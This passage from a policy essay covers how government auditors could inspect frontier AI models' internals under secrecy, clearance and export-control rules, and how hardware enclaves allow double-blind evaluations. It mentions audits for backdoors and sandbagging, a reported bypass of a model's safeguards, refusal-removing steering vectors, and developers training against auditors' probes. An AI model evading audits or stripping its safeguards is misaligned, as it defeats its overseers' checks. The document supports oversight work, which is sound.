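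The auditors then have to check that their copy of the model matches the one in use. They can compare the two files' digital fingerprints, since changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. Operators often round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it runs faster, which changes the fingerprint and slightly alters the activations. The auditors should examine the rounded version if analysts use it.

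Interpretability software is hard to bring into a secure facility. Academics and small research groups write most of the tools, and a typical tool depends on dozens of other free packages. Any of these could contain malicious code, so security staff have to review them before import. The Pentagon's repository of pre-checked software, Iron Bank, helps with common packages but is less likely to include a newly released research tool. If auditors find a bug during the audit, they have to fix it by hand or begin another import.

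A sensible team would rehearse the audit outside the facility first. It could run the whole audit on an open model with a similar design, fix what breaks, and then import the tools, spare packages, public text for comparison and any helper models together. The rehearsal would also show how long each step takes, which matters if the agency has booked the secure room for only four weeks.

### What isolation costs

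The lack of helper models may be the largest loss. If auditors train a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features and a person spends two minutes labelling each one, the labelling takes almost 2,200 hours, more than a working year. Outside a secure facility, auditors can send the passages that activate each feature to a commercial language model and get labels back within a day or so. Inside, they need a model cleared for the network to do this, or to run AuditBench's automated investigator or its best black-box tool.

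Several companies now supply models to classified networks, so the auditors could borrow one. This creates a conflict of interest if they use one supplier's model to examine the internals of a competitor's, or use a suspect model to label its own features. Bringing in their own open model avoids both problems, although it will probably be some months behind the best commercial ones.

Chips are the next constraint. A model with 70 billion weights needs two processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to run. Full fine-tuning, which did the most to expose sandbagging in the game run by the UK AI Security Institute, typically needs around 16 bytes per weight, or 1.1 terabytes in total, which would require about 15 such processors. Methods that train only a small add-on to the weights need far fewer. Storing the activations of a single layer for a billion tokens would take 16 terabytes, so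 the team would have to process them as the model produced them and discard most of them.

The best commercial models are probably much larger, though their developers do not publish the sizes. The government owns large classified machines, such as the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos, which has 2,560 combined processors suited to AI. The largest commercial sites have more than 100,000 chips. An auditor would also have to compete for time on Venado with weapons scientists, its main users.

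### Logs, notes and the RUSI framework

The facility's systems record what the auditors run, open and copy. Security officers need these logs to spot theft, and auditors can use them to prove which tests they ran. The logs also show what the auditors are investigating. A developer that can read them can learn which probes to train against, and an agency that can read them daily will know about an embarrassing finding before the auditors have confirmed it. It would be better to give the logs to a security office that has no stake in the model and release them to the other parties only after the report is finished.

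Nothing leaves the room, including handwritten notes, until a reviewer has checked it against the rules on releasing findings. Auditors must date these notes and mark them as classified working papers, and must treat any they still hold after 180 days as finished documents.

The most detailed public guide to managing outside evaluators is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert started with three workshops and consultations that involved 39 experts in all. They adopt the three access levels proposed by Charnock and colleagues, then split access into seven types, such as reading a model's internals, changing them, or seeing its training data. For each type, they rate the risk of theft, tampering, accidental exposure and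 several other harms.

Read access to the internals gets a high risk rating for theft and accidental exposure. Write access, which steering and fine-tuning require, gets the highest rating overall, because someone who can change the weights can insert a backdoor or remove a safeguard. That rating seems too severe for a secret audit. If the auditors work on a separate copy that the agency destroys afterwards, tampering could spoil the audit but could not affect the analysts' model. Read access is the greater worry in a secure facility, because a stolen copy is just as useful to a thief whichever machine it came from.

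The recommended controls include personnel screening, session logs, environments that block exports, and credentials that expire automatically. Many secure facilities already have similar controls, but commercial companies have less experience with them. Hurel and colleagues note that in 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

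Google supported the RUSI work, and the report describes its ratings as indicative expert judgements. The report covers companies and independent researchers who test closed commercial models, but not government evaluators. An agency could borrow its list of controls, but would have to work out for itself what happens when the same government employs the evaluator, owns the room and uses the model.

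### How an auditor gets a clearance

An agency or cleared company has to sponsor a candidate for an American security clearance, and it must do so for a specific job. The candidate fills in a long questionnaire, Standard Form 86, about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. Investigators check the answers and, for a top secret clearance, interview people who know the candidate. Adjudicators then weigh the results against the 13 guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4, which dates from 2017. With few exceptions the candidate must be a US citizen, which excludes many interpretability researchers.

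The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency carries out most background investigations for security clearances. According to its figures from late 2024, a new top-secret clearance for a contractor took about eight months from start to finish, and a secret clearance took four to five months. A 2004 law set a goal of 60 days for most cases. The agency has been working through its backlog since late 2024, so waits may now be shorter.

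New models come out faster than researchers can get clearance to audit them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major releases arrive roughly every 110 days. At 2024 processing speeds, a researcher who applied for a top-secret clearance on the day a model came out would receive it after two more releases. Agencies therefore need a standing pool of cleared auditors, and have to pay them between audits.

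Even a cleared auditor has to be "read in" to each compartment separately, with a briefing, a signature and sometimes a polygraph test. If a model was trained on data from many compartments, the agency must either read the auditors in to all of them, which program managers will resist, or split the work so that no auditor sees the whole. One auditor might then see a feature respond to a strange phrase, but only a colleague in another compartment would know that the phrase never occurs in real reports.

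The secrecy duties last for life. Everyone with a clearance signs a nondisclosure agreement, and those who get access to compartmented information also agree to submit any related writing for review before publication. The Supreme Court upheld a similar agreement in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) and let the government take the profits from a former CIA officer's book, even though the government had conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained nothing classified.

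Prepublication review is a serious burden for researchers whose careers depend on publishing. A new kind of probe that an auditor thought of inside a secure facility might have to go through review before it could appear in a paper, even if it worked just as well on open models. Some of the best researchers will refuse to work under these terms. Agencies could reduce the burden by agreeing in advance that general methods are unclassified unless they contain classified data.

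### Who could do the work

A developer's own cleared staff would start with a large advantage because they know how the model was trained, which tools work on it and what earlier versions did wrong. They can also often use colleagues' unpublished methods. In-house audits reduce the number of outsiders who see sensitive information, but Gomez and colleagues point out that they raise more doubts about independence than audits by an outside firm. One option Gomez and colleagues describe is for a chief auditor inside the company to report to its board and bring in outside specialists. That might work for a commercial release, but company directors without clearances could not read the findings on a classified model.

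Defence and intelligence agencies have the secure facilities, clearances and data to audit these models, and their fear of backdoors gives them a reason to do so. Outsiders cannot easily judge how skilled the agencies are at interpretability. The agencies also use the models, and an office that has promised a commander a working system by a certain date may not welcome the discovery of a fault that would delay it.

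Much of the government's existing testing runs through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, which chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. The taskforce began in November 2024 with members from the Defense Department (including the National Security Agency), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* adds that by May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. Members share expertise and equipment, develop new tests and run joint risk assessments.

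In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that the models will undergo testing in classified environments, but NIST says only that the agreements "support" such testing. Neither source mentions weights or activations. TRAINS could supply an auditor with nuclear or cyber experts who already hold clearances, but there is no public sign that it has examined a model's internals.

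Federally funded research and development centres could also serve as auditors. These are non-profit institutes, usually run by universities, that work almost entirely for the government. A policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* proposes four of them as assessors: MITRE's national security centre, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their sponsors restrict outside work, so AI developers can't use contracts to influence them.

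The memo responds to Executive Order 14409, under which agencies are building a classified test of new models' cyber capabilities. The NSA helps set the threshold, and its director alone decides which models exceed it. The memo proposes that a centre run the test in an isolated environment, keep full logs and report the model as over the threshold, under it or undetermined, leaving the final decision to the NSA. The suggested budget is $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. This covers measuring capabilities, but searching for hidden faults is more open-ended and could cost more per model.

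The centres are independent of the developers but much less independent of the government. All four are sponsored by agencies that must carry out the order, and they must disclose their activities fully to those sponsors. A centre funded by the Defense Department would not find it easy to report that a model the department favoured was unsafe.

JASON is a group of a few dozen academic scientists, many of them physicists, who have advised the US government on classified problems since 1960, typically over a summer. Its members have tenured jobs elsewhere, so they have less to lose by giving bad news. A summer is long enough for one audit, but a group that works mainly in summer could not do a new one every few months. JASON would also need to recruit more people who work on language models.

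The UK AI Security Institute may be the most skilled candidate. It assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues, and it has run one of the few serious auditing games. Its staff answer to another government, which helps with independence, but most would count as foreign nationals under American secrecy and export rules. The US government could not withdraw their British clearances, but it could still deny them access.

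| Candidate | Skill with model internals | Access | Who could lean on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's cleared staff | Highest for their own model | Weights and training history; classified data only if the agency agrees | Their employer, and the agency as its customer |
| Defence and intelligence agencies | Mostly unknown | Data, rooms and clearances; may lack the training history | Commanders and officials who want the model in use |
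| TRAINS members | Strong on weapons and cyber risks, unproven on internals | Cleared staff from many agencies | Their own agencies |
| Federally funded centres | Some experience in AI and cybersecurity | Existing secure facilities | The sponsoring agency |
| JASON | Strong general science, few specialists | Cleared members, short studies | Whoever holds the contract |
| UK AI Security Institute | High | Needs American permission | The British government, and Washington through access |

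### What the Anthropic ruling changes

Anthropic's knowledge of its model, Claude, became a legal liability this year. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally labelled the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March, largely for reasons given in a memorandum by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Michael cited Anthropic's refusal to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude, its ability to change the model's weights and guardrails, and an Anthropic executive's questioning of a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. He wrote that this questioning raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software.

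Anthropic replied in an April court filing that it had no "kill switch" and could neither see nor control its models once the Pentagon had deployed them. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), it also pointed out that the department could test models before deploying them. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

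On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic and for the government by two votes to one. The fullest public account is Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the opinion at length. The case depended on a 2018 procurement law that covers the risk of someone "manipulating" a product to deny its use. Judges Katsas and Rao held that manipulation does not require a bad motive. They answered the point that there was no back door by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber".

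Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deliberate and deceptive subversion, such as sabotage. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, an industry association that had supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling treats open contract terms as a security threat. On the other side, Thayer argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a vendor creates uncertainty for the military whenever it reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system.

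Thayer was responding to an August ruling in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down a parallel designation under a narrower law as unconstitutional retaliation. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the government's supporting record as "slim". The appeals court said it did not dispute the district court's conclusions under the narrower law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November.

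The case was about procurement and involved no audit, but it bears on who should audit models. The majority worried about the next version of the model, and an audit that finds no problems in the current version cannot settle that worry. A government that takes the ruling seriously would want someone other than the company that trained the model to audit every update. It is not obliged to do this, however, because the court accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" without a detailed inquiry into each use of Claude.

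The ruling also gives a developer's cleared staff a reason to keep quiet. An executive's question about how the military was using the model was among the grounds for excluding the company. If an employee auditing the model in a secure facility noticed from the prompts that analysts were using it in a way the contract forbade, the employee would have to consider how a complaint might hurt the employer.

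### Protecting the auditor

The government has even more power over individual auditors, because it can end their work by withdrawing their clearances. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a federal employment board could not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance, and judges have mostly declined to review such decisions since. A withdrawal can also affect the person's employer. In April 2025, President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency who had defended the integrity of the 2020 election. The order also suspended clearances at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs then worked.

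One option is to give auditors fixed terms. The agency would agree at the start that access lasts until a set date, that it can end access early only for a stated security reason, and that the team may then file whatever it has found with an inspector general. RUSI recommends expiry dates to stop outsiders from keeping access too long, but a set date could also protect auditors from early removal. Such an agreement could not stop a determined president from removing them, but it would make the removal visible to at least one office outside the chain of command, which is probably as much as a contract can do.

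Rival teams would help with both pressure and mistakes. If two teams each matched the 58% success rate of the best AuditBench tool and their errors were unrelated, at least one would succeed about 82% of the time. Real teams would gain less, because they would use similar tools and miss similar things. It would therefore make sense to choose teams with different biases, such as one from the developer and one from a federally funded centre, and to have them report separately before they compare findings. Adding a second team would give more people access to the secrets and double the computing time.

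A body that neither built the model nor uses it could fund the audits, which would keep an unpopular team employed. In 2019 the Pentagon office that held the JASON advisory group's contract declined to renew it, and the group survived because the National Nuclear Security Administration gave it a new contract. Congress could fund audits directly, or developers could pay into a common pool that someone else controls, a variation on the British centre where Huawei paid for the inspection of its own equipment. But the agency would still own the secure room and could decide which version of the model, and how much of its training data, the team could see.

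## Export-controlled models and foreign auditors

A model can be unclassified and still be off limits to a foreign auditor. Only people with a clearance and a need to know may see classified information, which excludes most Americans. Export control depends instead on the recipient's nationality and location. A company that sells access to its own model and lets any American employee study the weights can still need a government licence to show them to a French employee in the same office.

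The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces these rules for technology with both civilian and military uses through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines releasing controlled "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons, so a Chinese citizen with a green card could inspect the weights, though they could not normally get a clearance.

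SLAC's *Deemed Export*, a guide from a physics laboratory in California, counts letting someone read specifications or talking to them about the technology as a release, even if no file is handed over. An auditor could therefore export technology by describing it to a colleague in casual conversation.

### The June 2026 letters

In a letter Anthropic received on 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic had just released both models; Fable 5 is a weaker version of Mythos 5 for the general public. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. PYMNTS's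 *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the company risked prosecution if it did not comply.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company needs a licence for a particular item. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public comment. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground fits the order badly, because Lutnick's restriction applied to foreigners regardless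 of their country or any link to military intelligence.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government (reportedly Amazon) had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and make a working cyber weapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said this had exposed only minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, and no tester had found a general way around them.

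Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. Their letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision and asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation process in the 2018 act. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks and pointed to CAISI, the testing centre at NIST, as the office that does such assessments, but he did not describe this one.

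In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The partners Anthropic described were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not mention Fable 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks.

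Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned and before any ruling, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

The order barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from Mythos 5 for two weeks, and from Fable 5, the model with the disputed safeguards, for 18 days. Rozenshtein warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that a control on the weights could shut out some of the people needed to fix the fault. It could also discourage auditors from reporting faults, since reporting a serious one might lead to an order that ends their own access.

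### Whether a model's answer is an export

Fable users receive text but never the weights. Commerce treated this access as a release of the model, which was new. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

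Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also argues from the wording of the regulations. BIS explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology, and that "theoretical or potential access" is not enough. Commerce could reply that a rival can question a model many thousands of times and train a copy on the answers, a process known as distillation. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's answer a release.

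Commerce has a better argument for controlling particular answers. The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers an answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack. That might justify controlling working attack code, but it would not obviously justify blocking everything Fable writes for foreigners, including recipes and cover letters. Lutnick's letter named the models, not any category of answers.

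Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest fit for export control, so the legal risk rises with the auditor's level of access. Giving a foreign auditor access to the weights is close to the ordinary meaning of a deemed export, while the government would have to rely on its weakest theory to restrict black-box testing.

### Controls on weights since January 2025

The only general American control on model weights, the AI Diffusion Rule, never went into operation. The outgoing Biden administration issued it in January 2025, putting certain weights on the export control list under the code 4E091. It covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination unless an exception applied. BIS would have presumed approval for a list of allies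 and denial for everyone else. The rule left out open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open ones, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office, noted that the rule was still legally in effect. BIS removed the rule, including code 4E091, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

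The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The requirement applies to the transfer of the chips, not to the remote use of models. BIS thus avoided saying in a general rule that remote access is itself an export.

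As of early December 2026, no published rule specifically controls model weights, and the June letters no longer apply. Technology that is subject to the EAR but not on the control list can usually go to an ally such as Britain without a licence, unless the recipient or intended use is restricted. But "is informed" letters are private, so an auditor cannot be sure that a particular model can be shared without a licence, or that this will remain true throughout an audit. Under a voluntary process, developers can show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler said in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow that process.

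### What would count as controlled technology

If Commerce again controlled a model through such a letter, the control would most clearly cover the model's weights. Emailing them to London would be an export, and letting a foreign auditor inspect them in California would be a deemed export. A copy that the auditors fine-tuned as a test would probably be controlled too, since it would contain nearly everything in the original.

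A lawyer could object that weights resemble object code, because a computer runs them and nobody can read them. On that view, showing them to a foreigner inside the United States would not be a deemed export, though sending them abroad would still be an export. The 2025 rule avoided this problem by listing weights as technology (the "E" in 4E091) instead of software. That rule is gone, but an auditor who relied on the objection would still be taking a risk. Rozenshtein calls the weights the technology itself, and access to them is probably a release, according to the Harvard Law Review.

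Whether export controls cover activations is arguable and depends partly on how many are recorded. A graph of a few vectors reveals little about how to build or run the model, and BIS has said that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release. But a large enough recording would reveal a layer's weights, and the regulations set no number of vectors at which a recording counts as a copy, so a developer would be wise to treat bulk recordings like weights.

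A trained probe for one layer of Llama 3.3 70B consists of only 8,193 numbers and is useless without the model's activations. It is hard to classify as information required to build or run the model, since the model worked without it. A steering vector that switches off refusals is riskier. Lutnick acted because he feared what Fable could do without its safeguards, and such a vector would help remove them.

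Whether export controls apply to a feature description depends more on its subject than on who wrote it. The label "French text" is harmless, but one that explains how to exploit a flaw in a particular make of router might be technology for a cyberattack. The control list's entry on intrusion software exempts vulnerability disclosure, so auditors should be able to report such a flaw to the people who will fix it.

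A written report that gives the tests, scores and conclusion would probably contain no controlled technology. But auditors with the deepest access also get a detailed account of the training data, and may learn how the developer trained the model. If they copied the training recipe into an appendix, the appendix could count as technology for developing the model.

Two exclusions remove much ordinary research from these rules. One covers published technology and software, meaning anything that anyone can get without restrictions on passing it on, so a team of any nationality can generally study an open model such as Llama. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could have used this exclusion for Fable. The argument seems to fit Fable's answers better than its weights, which Anthropic never published. An owner can generally remove its own unclassified technology from the EAR's scope by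 publishing it, but publishing a classified document does not declassify it.

The exclusion for fundamental research covers basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports* explains. It applies to the results, but not to controlled material supplied for the work. A university could publish a new way to train probes, but its foreign students would still need a licence to try the method on controlled weights. The university would lose the exclusion if it let the developer block publication, but it could let the developer check a draft for accidentally disclosed trade secrets.

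### Defence articles and technical data

Models built for weapons can fall under a stricter regime, the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). ITAR controls defence articles and "technical data", meaning information needed to design, make, operate, repair or modify those articles. Technical data can be unclassified, and includes software directly related to a defence article. ITAR has no exception for object code, so arguing that a model's weights are unreadable would not exempt them.

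A commercial chatbot does not become a defence article because a soldier uses it. But if a contractor fine-tuned it on the design of a missile's guidance system, the new weights might be able to reproduce that design, and a careful lawyer would treat them as technical data. The State Department does not appear to have said publicly how it would classify such weights.

ITAR restrictions also depend on an auditor's past citizenships. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a university compliance guide, explains that a release under ITAR counts as an export to every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, or holds permanent residency. The EAR count only the most recent one. If an auditor gave up Iranian citizenship twenty years ago and is now British, a release to them is an export only to Britain under the EAR, but to both Britain and Iran under ITAR. The State Department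 normally refuses licences for Iran.

### A British evaluator with a mixed team

If an evaluator in London has a contract to inspect an American model, including its weights and activations, sending the weights to London is an export to Britain. If the evaluator then shows them to an employee from another country, that is legally a second transfer, called a deemed reexport, which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as a release to a foreign person who is from a country other than the one where the release takes place.

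| Member of the team | Countries that count under the EAR | Countries that count under ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| British citizen from birth | Britain | Britain |
| British citizen, formerly Iranian | Britain | Britain and Iran |
| Chinese citizen, later a permanent resident of Britain | Britain | Britain and China |
| Indian citizen on a work visa | India | India |
| American citizen | None | None |

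Under an ordinary EAR control, only the Indian auditor would add a country to the application. The EAR also exempt some releases to the permanent staff of an organisation already authorised to hold the technology. For ITAR data, the former Iranian and the Chinese citizen would be the hardest to approve. Since 2024 an exemption linked to the AUKUS defence pact has let approved British users receive many defence items without a licence, but it excludes some technologies, and the evaluator would first have to qualify. Under a letter like the one of 12 June, all four foreigners would need permission regardless of these distinctions.

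With a **licence**, the whole team could use every method. The developer would normally apply, describing the technology, the people and the precautions against leaks. The departments of State, Defense and Energy could review the application. A 1995 executive order gives the government 90 days to decide or refer the case to the president, but the Pentagon wants to field new models within 30 days. Commerce can move faster, and it exempted Anthropic's partners and their foreign staff after two weeks. A British evaluator could ask in advance for a similar exemption covering several models, though the partners Anthropic described were all American.

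Whether a **team of nationals only** would be simpler depends on which nationals. The American could inspect the weights at the developer's office in the United States without a licence, but could not then describe any controlled technology to the other four, who could only suggest tests and read a summary. An all-British team would still need a licence under a June-style letter, and would lose the Indian and Chinese auditors' skills. The evaluator would also need legal advice before assigning work by passport, because British equality law protects people from discrimination based on nationality.

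Remote work would keep the weights in the United States. The London team could write a probe and 1,000 test prompts, have the developer run them, and get back one agreed score per prompt. The team could not reconstruct a usable copy of any large layer from these scores, because even a single activation vector in a model the size of Llama 3.3 70B holds more than 1,000 numbers. This should not need a licence under BIS's traditional view of remote access, but it might under the view Lutnick took in June, because the team would still be using the model. A developer facing possible prosecution would probably insist on a licence.

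Remote work also makes it harder to investigate unexpected results. If 40 of the 1,000 scores looked odd, the auditors could not inspect the activations behind them and would have to agree a new test with the developer. The evaluator would do best to apply for a licence when it signs the contract, begin with remote tests if the developer's lawyers allow them, and send its American colleague to investigate odd results on site. During the remote tests, the developer would have to trust that the team's code did not hide weights in the scores, and the team would have to trust that the developer had run the code on the right model. Hardware enclaves could reduce the need for trust on both sides.

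## Hardware enclaves that hide the weights and the tests

A hardware enclave is a protected area of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted so that the machine's operator cannot read it. In a remote audit, the developer loads the weights and the auditors load their tests. A program that both have approved then runs inside the enclave, and only the agreed result comes out.

The auditors' need for secrecy usually gets less attention than the developer's. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI* (2025) argues that outsiders cannot fully trust an evaluation if the evaluators have no privacy from the company they are testing. A developer that sees the test questions can train a model on them, perhaps by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of the 31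 models it examined. A classified audit may also involve a third secret, the agency's own prompts or training data.

### How an enclave shows what it is running

An ordinary computer can encrypt stored files and outgoing messages, but it has to decrypt data to work on them, and an administrator can then read them in memory. In an enclave, the processor encrypts data before writing them to main memory and decrypts them only inside the chip. It creates a new key each time an enclave starts and destroys that key when the enclave stops. According to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, even the core of the operating system cannot read this memory, and the usual debugging tools do not work inside the enclave.

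AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so these need protection too. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, explain that on NVIDIA's chips the GPU's cores and its own memory are inside the protected boundary, so they handle data unencrypted and at full speed. Encryption covers the main processor's memory and the link between that processor and the GPU.

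Encrypted memory does not show which program is running, so a dishonest operator could start one that copies every prompt to a log. Measurement guards against this by having each layer of software, from the firmware up to the application, take a digital fingerprint of the next layer before starting it. Adding a single line of code would change the fingerprint.

The chip then signs the list of fingerprints to produce a statement called the attestation. The signing key derives from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that authenticate each genuine chip. Before sending anything, the auditors check the signature and compare the fingerprints with the expected ones. They also check that the statement includes a random number they have just supplied, so that nobody can pass off an old statement as new. The statement also contains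 a public key that the enclave made when it started. The auditors use this key to secure their connection, so that their data can reach only the enclave they have checked. The developer makes the same checks, and NVIDIA describes a setup in which the enclave receives the key to decrypt the model only after passing them.

A fingerprint is a string of digits, so the auditors still need to know which program it belongs to. If the source code is public and the build is reproducible, anyone can compile the code and get an identical file with the same fingerprint. One honest outsider who gets a different fingerprint can expose a substitution. The processor's internal software is closed, so nobody outside the chip maker can rebuild it, and users have to rely on Intel or AMD. Trask and colleagues point out that this software is the same for every customer, so a cloud operator can't alter it for one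 victim.

### A double-blind evaluation from launch to result

Trask and colleagues use an old puzzle to introduce double-blind evaluation, in which the developer cannot see the tests and the evaluator cannot see the model. In the puzzle, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their balances. With an enclave, they could read a short program that compares two numbers, check through attestation that the enclave is running it, and each send in a figure. Evaluating a model is harder because the code that runs the model and the code that grades it may both contain trade secrets, so the two sides cannot read all the code.

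Their solution is to let each party black out parts of its code. Software then confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and none that could send data out. The evaluator does not learn how the model works, but can be fairly confident that the hidden code has no route to the network. The whole process has seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs them, the evaluator gathers the prompts and the grading code, and they agree to work together.
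2. One of them starts the enclave, perhaps in a commercial cloud, and pays for it. This party can switch it off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each party asks the enclave for an attestation and checks it.
4. If their programs have to fit closely together, they exchange mock versions of the model or the test to develop against.
5. Each uploads its real code, with any redactions, and its secret files through an encrypted connection.
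6. Each reviews the other's code, along with the confirmation about the hidden parts, and approves or refuses it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the evaluation and sends the result to one or both of them, as they chose earlier. They then close it down.

Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review, rather than computing power. This would be a bigger problem for an interpretability audit than for a benchmark, because interpretability auditors rarely know in advance what they will want to compute, and each new idea would require new code and another review. In a four-week audit, it would be sensible for both sides to approve a set of general tools at the start, such as a program that trains a probe on whatever labelled texts the auditors supply.

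### The Gemini pilot

The non-profit OpenMined makes PySyft, the software that coordinates these steps. In 2024 it tried an early version with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the UK AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Bejan, Mishra and colleagues, presents the trial as a test of whether such methods were practical at all. The evaluation ran in under two hours once the files were in place, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). But neither side had anything to hide, because the model was GPT-2 and the test was a five-row sample of a public set of biology questions.

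In August 2026, Google announced the first double-blind evaluation of a leading company's private model (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from 2025. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and they covered subjects such as chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own private prompts, which tried to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. The enclave ran in Google's cloud on one NVIDIA H100 GPU and an Intel processor with TDX, Intel's enclave feature.

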